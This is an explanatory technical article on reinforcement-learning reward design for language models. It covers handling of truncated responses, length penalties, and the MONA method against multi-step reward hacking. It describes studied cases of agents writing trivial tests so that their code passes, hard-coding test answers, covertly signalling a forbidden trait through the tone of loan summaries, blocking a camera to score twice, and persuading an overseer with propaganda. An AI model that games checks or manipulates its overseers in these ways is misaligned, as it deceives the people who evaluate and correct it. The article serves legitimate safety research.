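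They also tried a milder version that masks unfinished responses but still counts their zeros in the average. In the formula, this keeps a fraction 1 − p of the pressure to finish, and the results did fall between those of full masking and no masking.

### When masking helped

Masking did better in other experiments, at least under short limits. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, reports that masking raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36 per cent. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares masking with a negative reward at four limits. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests masking at three limits, and *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests it on programming problems.

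| Source | Starting model | Limit in training | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8K | More unfinished responses, no gain when tested at 32K |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Their own 7B model | 8K | Clear gain |
| | | 16K | Smaller gain |
| | | 24K | About equal |
| | | 32K | Slightly worse |
| Liu, Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 8K | Substantial gain |
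| | | 20K | Little gain |
| Li, Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 8K | Early peak, then decline |

Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute their pattern to the number of unfair penalties. At 8K, about 30 per cent of responses went over the limit at first, so punishing them added a lot of noise, while fewer responses went over the higher limits. But this can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues found no benefit at 8K, even though more of their model's responses were unfinished at the start. The two studies also used different starting models and training data, and no experiment has separated these causes.

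Masking did little harm at 32K. The model scored 70.2 per cent on AIME 2024 when trained with masking and 71.4 without it. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7, so the gap could be chance. However, masking also lowered scores on the other three tests, with the largest drop, 2.9 points, on a set of programming problems. Liu, Yang and colleagues think the unmasked model did better because it had learned to write more concisely. It still scored higher when they doubled the limit in testing to 64K, though its lead on mathematics narrowed.

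Liu, Liu and colleagues found that masking made responses longer at 20K, as the formula would suggest, but shorter at 8K. Without masking, responses that repeat themselves and never end made up a growing share of those that hit the limit, whereas with masking that share dropped and stayed low. The researchers suggest that a model penalized for unfinished reasoning becomes worse at judging when to stop. The drop is evidence against the simple prediction that masking causes endless output, but it doesn't prove that there were fewer repetitive responses. The share would also fall if masking let more sensible reasoning run up to the limit.

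The results from Li, Huang and colleagues fit the prediction better. The more unfinished responses they masked, the faster response length grew and the closer to the limit it settled. Masking 30 per cent of them produced growth about as fast as masking them all. Accuracy rose quickly and then declined. Their remedy is to mask only a random share of the unfinished responses, and none whose last 128 tokens repeat the 128 before them. The unmasked ones still count as failures, so running past the limit can still be penalised. Training was more stable with this method, and final accuracy was higher than with full masking or no masking.

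### DAPO's graded penalty

DAPO's other remedy is to make the penalty grow gradually as a response nears the limit. For a response of L tokens, a limit of L_max and a penalty zone of L_cache tokens below it, the method adds to the reward

0 if L ≤ L_max − L_cache;

(L_max − L_cache − L)/L_cache if L_max − L_cache < L ≤ L_max;

−1 if L > L_max.

In the DAPO experiments, the limit was 20,480 tokens and the penalty zone was the last 4,096. Before the penalty, a correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned −1. A correct answer of 16,000 tokens kept its full reward of 1, one of 18,432 tokens earned 0.5, and one that ended exactly at the limit earned 0, which was still more than a short wrong answer earned. Unlike a sudden cut-off, the penalty discourages excess length while answers can still earn credit for being correct.

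Adding the penalty raised the AIME score from 38 to 41 per cent. DAPO added its components one after another, so this gain might have been different in another order. *MedPsy* (2026), which describes small medical models, tested the penalty by removing it. Without the penalty, between 0.16 and 0.74 per cent of responses hit the limit and average length rose slowly, even though the average was far below the penalty zone for almost the whole run.

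A graded length penalty still reduces the reward for long but correct reasoning. *DARTS* (2026) reports that a larger length penalty lowered results on other tasks by 2 to 7 per cent.

### What a short limit does to hard problems

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, measured how much a short length limit hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They treated unfinished responses as wrong. MATH500 is a set of easier competition problems. The token counts are averages over four tests.

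| Limit in training | Tokens per response | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10,177 | 83.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 | 2,915 | 81.8% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 | 2,009 | 80.9% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 | 1,646 | 77.7% | 19.2% |

Training with an 8K-token response limit cut token use by 71 per cent but lowered scores by 4.1 points on AIME and 2.1 points on MATH500. More than 75 per cent of the model's AIME responses had been longer than 8,192 tokens, against 15 per cent on MATH500, so the limit penalized the reasoning that hard problems needed. A model that earns more reward this way is hacking it if the designer wanted the best possible answers, but this is roughly the intended trade-off if the designer wanted cheaper ones.

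Liu, Zhou and colleagues avoided this loss in other runs by setting a generous limit and giving correct answers a bonus for staying under a target length. A long correct answer lost the bonus but kept its basic reward. When the target adapted to each problem's difficulty, AIME accuracy rose by 6.1 points and token use on that test fell by 63 per cent. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) likewise found in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* that longer responses are not always better. Their Qwen3-4B model scored 24.7 per cent on AIME 2024 with responses of about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5 per cent when training let them grow past 12,000.

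A short limit can also bias training without giving the model any incentive to be brief. In *DLER* (2025), all 16 attempts at many problems scored zero, mostly because they were too long. Those problems contributed nothing to training, so the model learned mainly from easy ones, and its responses settled at about 2,000 tokens although the limit was 4,000. A correct answer received the same reward at 2,000 tokens as at 3,900, so the cause was bias in the data, not reward hacking. Excluding problems that were too easy, as well as those that were too hard, let the model use the full 4,000 tokens again.

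### Credit for unfinished work

Giving credit for the finished part of a response avoids the all-or-nothing reward, but it can remove the model's incentive to finish within the limit. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), language models graded legal and financial answers against a list of criteria. Average length grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just under the 5,000-token limit, and by the end between 35 and 96 per cent of responses were cut off, probably because an unfinished answer can still meet many of the criteria. The paper does not include a specific test for reward hacking, so it is unclear whether the extra length was padding or useful detail.

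In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) have the model answer three problems in one response with a shared limit of 8,000 tokens. The reward is the number of correct answers divided by three, so a response that hits the limit still earns partial credit for any correct answers. If four attempts all hit the limit after giving 0, 1, 2 and 1 correct answers, their rewards are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and ⅓, so the model can learn which attempt was best. The shared limit also discourages waste, because rambling on the first problem leaves fewer tokens for the others.

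The shared limit still discourages the model from spending longer on hard problems. Suppose extra reasoning would raise its chance of solving the first problem from 30 to 50 per cent, but leave no room for another problem it has a 60 per cent chance of solving. The model then earns more reward on average by skipping the extra reasoning.

For a 4-billion-parameter model, the method used 82 per cent fewer tokens per training step than ordinary training with a 32K limit. Average accuracy on single problems rose from 75.3 per cent before training to 77.7 per cent after it, but this comparison doesn't show whether ordinary training would have done better.

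Yang and colleagues prove that attempts with different numbers of correct answers always produce a training signal, even if every attempt is cut off. They also bound the noise in that signal, assuming that success on one problem is independent of success on the others, but this assumption can fail when the problems share a length limit. Neither result guarantees that true accuracy will rise, nor do the papers on zero rewards, masking and graded penalties, which report only experiments with particular models and limits.

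## Training on a short horizon with an overseer's forecast

Raising a time or length limit lets a learner record more of what happens, but it doesn't help if the agent has already disabled the recording. Suppose an agent covers a sensor on Monday and on Tuesday causes damage that the sensor would have caught. The agent receives no penalty on either day, and ordinary training credits covering the sensor with Tuesday's reward.

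To remove this credit, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The *overseer* is whoever or whatever supplies the rewards, such as a person or another language model. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

### Single-step and multi-step reward hacking

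In *single-step reward hacking*, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action, as when the shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, covering the sensor earns no reward by itself, and causing the damage with the sensor uncovered would bring a penalty.

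Farquhar and colleagues argue that multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect. An overseer who judges a single step with ten possible actions has ten cases to consider, but five such steps allow 100,000 possible sequences. Early steps can also make the evaluation of later ones unreliable, or lead to situations that no person has seen before. Developers usually fix reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which doesn't work for hacks they miss. MONA is meant to leave them with only the easier, single-step problem.

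### What the training maximises

At step i, ordinary training favours the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the episode. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ, the *approval*, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. In practice, the developer cuts each recorded episode into episodes of one step, adds the approval to each reward and runs an ordinary algorithm on the result.

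Without the overseer's approval, MONA would be the same as ordinary training with a discount factor of 0, and the agent would have no incentive to prepare for later steps. Cutting episodes into single steps would also leave every later harm out of the objective. Only the approval can account for those harms, so the objective still omits any that the overseer doesn't foresee.

In the original shortcut example, the immediate reward is 1 for the shortcut and 0.6 for the careful action. If the overseer assigns probability b to the shortcut causing its harm of 2, the approval is −2b, and MONA favours the careful action when b is above 0.2. An ordinary learner made the same choice only when more than 20 per cent of the harms were recorded. MONA can do so without any record of the harm, provided the overseer expects it with a probability above 0.2.

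### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show which variables affect which others. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if it could do better on its training objective by controlling that variable. An earlier result shows that this incentive exists exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's action, through the variable, to a reward in the objective for that action.

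Under ordinary training, the action aᵢ affects the state sᵢ, which affects every later state and reward:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ.

In ordinary RL, the objective includes all later rewards, so the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, the causal diagram has the same arrows, because actions still have later effects, but the objective for aᵢ includes only rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ. The agent therefore has a control incentive over sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, but nothing later.

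The theorem doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making an action look more useful than it is. It also requires the approval not to depend on what happens later. If the overseer waits to see the outcome, there is a new path from the action through later states to rᵢᴬ, and the agent again has an incentive to control those states.

### An agent that writes its own tests

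In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests for the problem and then a program, and the training system scored the program by running those tests. This setup represents tasks in which developers can't fully check the work and have to rely on the agent for part of the evaluation.

Another copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for whether they were valid and correct, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length, and this reward had ten times the weight of the test rating. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards.

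Suppose the agent's program would pass 70 per cent of a thorough set of tests and 100 per cent of a trivial set. Even if the rater gave the thorough tests 1 and the trivial tests 0, ordinary training would favour the trivial ones:

thorough: 0.1 × 1 + 0.7 = 0.8;

trivial: 0.1 × 0 + 1 = 1.

MONA leaves the second term out when it trains the test-writing step, so the thorough tests win by 0.1 to 0.

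After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the list unchanged. The agent's recorded return was high, but it did badly on held-out tests. The agent trained with MONA had a lower recorded return and did better on those tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

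To leave room for improvement, they had told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected what the model tried during training.

In an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, Daniel Filan objected that a trivial test in this experiment can be perfectly correct, so it should earn full marks under MONA too (*David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan 2025). Lindner replied that the rater had probably favoured more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness, and that the team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. MONA removes the reward for writing easy tests, but something else has to make the agent write good ones, perhaps a slight preference on the overseer's part or a habit the model already has.

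In another task, an agent summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its own summaries. Ordinary training taught it to use the tone of its summaries to covertly signal a characteristic it was not supposed to consider, but training with MONA did not.

### Blocking a camera to score twice

Camera Dropbox is a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves from cell to cell. The standard board has 16 cells, two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push the other box in undetected and then push in the blocking box as well.

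The recorded reward is 1 for every box. The true reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for each later one. Both include a penalty of 0.01 per step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. If pushing in one box takes 10 steps and the hack takes 25, the returns are:

| Behaviour | Recorded return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Push in one box | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 |
| Block the camera and push in both | 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 | 1 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

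Blocking the camera raises the recorded return by 0.85 and lowers the true return by 1.15. The exact number of steps hardly matters, because even a hack that took all 50 steps would have a recorded return of 1.5, while pushing in one box always gives less than 1.

In the main test of MONA, the approval was the true return that the agent could still get from its new position by pushing in one box as quickly as possible. When the agent is 10 steps from finishing, a step in the right direction scores −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90. If a step towards blocking the camera leaves the agent with 11 steps to go, it scores −0.01 + 0.89 = 0.88. The reward for the second box comes much later, so it doesn't affect the choice.

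The *optimisation horizon* is the number of future steps whose rewards influence the training of the present action. MONA has a horizon of 1, while ordinary training has a horizon as long as the episode. As expected, the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, while agents trained on a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it learned to hack only at longer horizons.

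Farquhar and colleagues also tested inaccurate forecasts by adding random errors to the approval. The agent with a horizon of 1 then completed the task less reliably, but a somewhat longer horizon restored its performance. Even with large errors, the agent did well without hacking over a range of horizons.

Shortening the horizon doesn't always make an agent safer or less effective, though. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts only the first reward takes the first path, which totals 91, while an agent that counts the first two takes the second, which totals −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example with these totals to show why they can't prove that shortening the horizon rules out a particular class of hacks.

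### An overseer that has to learn

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an overseer that knew the best way to do the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the published code and tried overseers that had to learn what to approve of. In the best run, one simple classifier estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so an action with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 would score 0.5.

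| Training with PPO | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1,000,000 |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary training and the perfect overseer come from result files that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath used those files to confirm the published contrast but didn't repeat the full training.

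The learned overseer's run was about 650 times shorter, equivalent to about 31 full-length episodes. The other trial runs had between 768 and 3,072 steps, and most settings had only one run. An agent that wanders for 50 steps without scoring gets −0.5, and this agent's average true return was −0.363, so it had barely learned the task. The hack takes more steps than the intended behaviour and is harder to find by chance. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The 0 per cent is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and the fall from 99.9 to 11.9 per cent is equally weak evidence of how much it reduces performance.

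Longer training wouldn't show whether such an overseer could work elsewhere, because the second classifier needs examples that someone has labelled as hacking. These are easy to produce in a gridworld, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that overseers don't recognise.

### When the forecast uses real outcomes

Replacing the overseer's forecast with a test of what actually happens can bring back reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a second model that was not being trained, let it make the decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval of the summary. Although the training still covered only one step, the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the second model to the decision with the higher reward.

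Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Rejects plans whose benefit the overseer can't see |
| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | May predict the reward from a hack without revealing that it is a hack |
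| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Equivalent to ordinary training |

They expect the overseer's own prediction of usefulness to often be the right choice, and used it in the main experiments with language models.

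An overseer won't approve of the steps that prepare for a hack if the overseer doesn't foresee its reward or understands the whole plan. Filan points out that the danger arises when the overseer correctly predicts a high reward but can't tell that the agent will get it in a bad way. For example, an agent might set up a company whose only instruction is to maximise profit. The overseer could reasonably predict a profit without knowing that the company will break the law to make it. Lindner thinks this combination of good prediction and poor understanding is uncommon in a human overseer, but agrees that it could arise with a prediction market.

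The same problem limits two performance guarantees in the MONA paper. MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the future reward that the best policy would get, and it does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the future reward that the expert would get. In both guarantees, performance is measured by the recorded reward. In Camera Dropbox, an overseer who perfectly predicted the recorded return would value blocking the camera at 1.75 and working normally at 0.90, so MONA would learn to hack. The perfect overseer in the experiments prevented this because it forecast the true return.

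### Forecasts or outcomes

The hindsight experiments described earlier led Liang and colleagues to the opposite conclusion, that raters should see an outcome before they judge. Farquhar and colleagues discuss that work and argue that rewarding outcomes teaches agents to influence those outcomes.

The two sides are concerned with different harms:

| Behaviour | Judged before the outcome | Judged after the outcome |
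|---|---|---|
| Falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution | Rewarded if the overseer believes the claim | Penalised, because the television lacks 8K |
| Blocking the camera in order to score twice | Not rewarded, because it doesn't help to push in one box | Rewarded if the evaluator sees only the score |

The false claim, a single-step hack, works by creating a wrong expectation, which the outcome then corrects. Blocking the camera is a multi-step hack that changes the recorded outcome, so waiting for that outcome makes the rating less accurate.

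The experiments are consistent with each other because their outcome measures differed in what they included. The simulated outcome in the shopping study included what the customer cared about most, whether the product met the requirement. The outcome measure in the loan task left out the rule that the agent was breaking. An independent simulation stops an assistant from making a result look better through persuasion, but it doesn't stop the assistant from producing a result that scores well for the wrong reason.

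Seeing what follows an action does help an evaluator recognise useful preparation. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), models acting as judges scored 2,849 actions from 167 runs of an agent. Showing the judges an action's immediate result moved that action by an average of 1.95 places in their ranking. In one run, the agent had to heat a mug, and opening the microwave scored 0.18 when a judge saw no further than the immediate result. The score rose to 0.66 when the judge saw the agent heat the mug, and to 0.76 when it saw the whole run. An overseer who has to forecast what follows could undervalue such a step. But a judge who sees what follows could also give credit to blocking a camera because of what that later made possible.

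### What each method costs

Hindsight ratings require simulating the outcome accurately or waiting for the real one, but they raised customers' true utility in the shopping study. MONA lowered the recorded return in the test-writing task but improved true performance. However, Farquhar and colleagues chose tasks in which the recorded reward was misleading, so their results don't show how much MONA would reduce performance where the reward is accurate.

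Training with MONA would probably make an agent worse at Go, where the rules define winning exactly. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a famous and very unusual move, number 37, in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because people couldn't foresee its benefit.

Filan was less sure, since the commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it once they had seen it. Filan suggested training a Go program with approval from a program of strong amateur level, then measuring how far the trained program surpasses its overseer. Lindner expects that agents trained with MONA can surpass their overseers, because it is easier to judge an idea than to come up with it. For example, a researcher may recognise an excellent research proposal that they couldn't have thought of themselves.

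Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to first improve how they detect reward hacking, and to consider MONA when agents can find strategies that people no longer understand, or when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

### Combining the two

Mathematically, a developer can use simulated outcomes within a step and the overseer's forecast beyond it. For example, they could simulate a customer's purchase after a single reply, which would expose a false claim about 8K. The reply would get no credit for rewards the assistant earned in later conversations, so the assistant would have no incentive to prepare for them. Neither paper tests this combination.

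The loan task shows what could go wrong, because the approval there came from an outcome only one step later. To avoid this, a developer would need an outcome measure that covers the relevant harms, or would have to show the overseer how the outcome came about. Lindner made a related point with the example of an agent that designs a chemical to make its overseer feel good and approve of everything. An overseer who has already taken the chemical will rate it highly, but one who sees a simulation of this beforehand may become suspicious.

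The developer must also decide how long a step should be. Lindner suggests the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or start a plan from which people couldn't recover. For an agent that works for a day on a research problem, the overseer might judge the approach after an hour instead of the result at the end. Longer steps let the agent discover more on its own but give it more opportunity to hack the reward within a step.

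### Hacks that remain possible

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed each tested input with its expected answer and handled no other inputs. This program passes every test, however good the tests are. The length penalty of 0.002 per character discouraged it, since ten 40-character cases would lose 0.8 in reward. The designers could choose that penalty because they recognised the hack.

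An agent can also try to manipulate its overseer. Filan describes a 2020 argument by the researcher Richard Ngo about an agent that writes a book one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book. If the book will contain propaganda that would persuade the overseer, imagining it may also persuade them, and they then give the first paragraph a high rating. The overseer has then rewarded a plan that takes many steps, although the training counted only one step.

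Lindner agrees that such a policy could get the highest possible score under MONA, but thinks training is unlikely to find it. An agent that isn't already trying to manipulate anyone would have to come across opening paragraphs that happen to earn more approval than honest ones. Filan replies that training could reach such a policy if the early steps are easy to find and each one influences the overseer a little more.

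Finally, an agent may have goals that didn't come from its reward. A language model brings habits from earlier training, and these might lead it to cover a sensor. MONA gives it no reward for doing so, but training will remove the behaviour only if the overseer rates it below the alternatives. When Farquhar and colleagues started training in Camera Dropbox from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA replaced it with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed. The overseer in that test knew the best way to do the task and so rated every detour lower. With an overseer who saw nothing wrong with moving a box in front of the camera, training might not have changed the policy.
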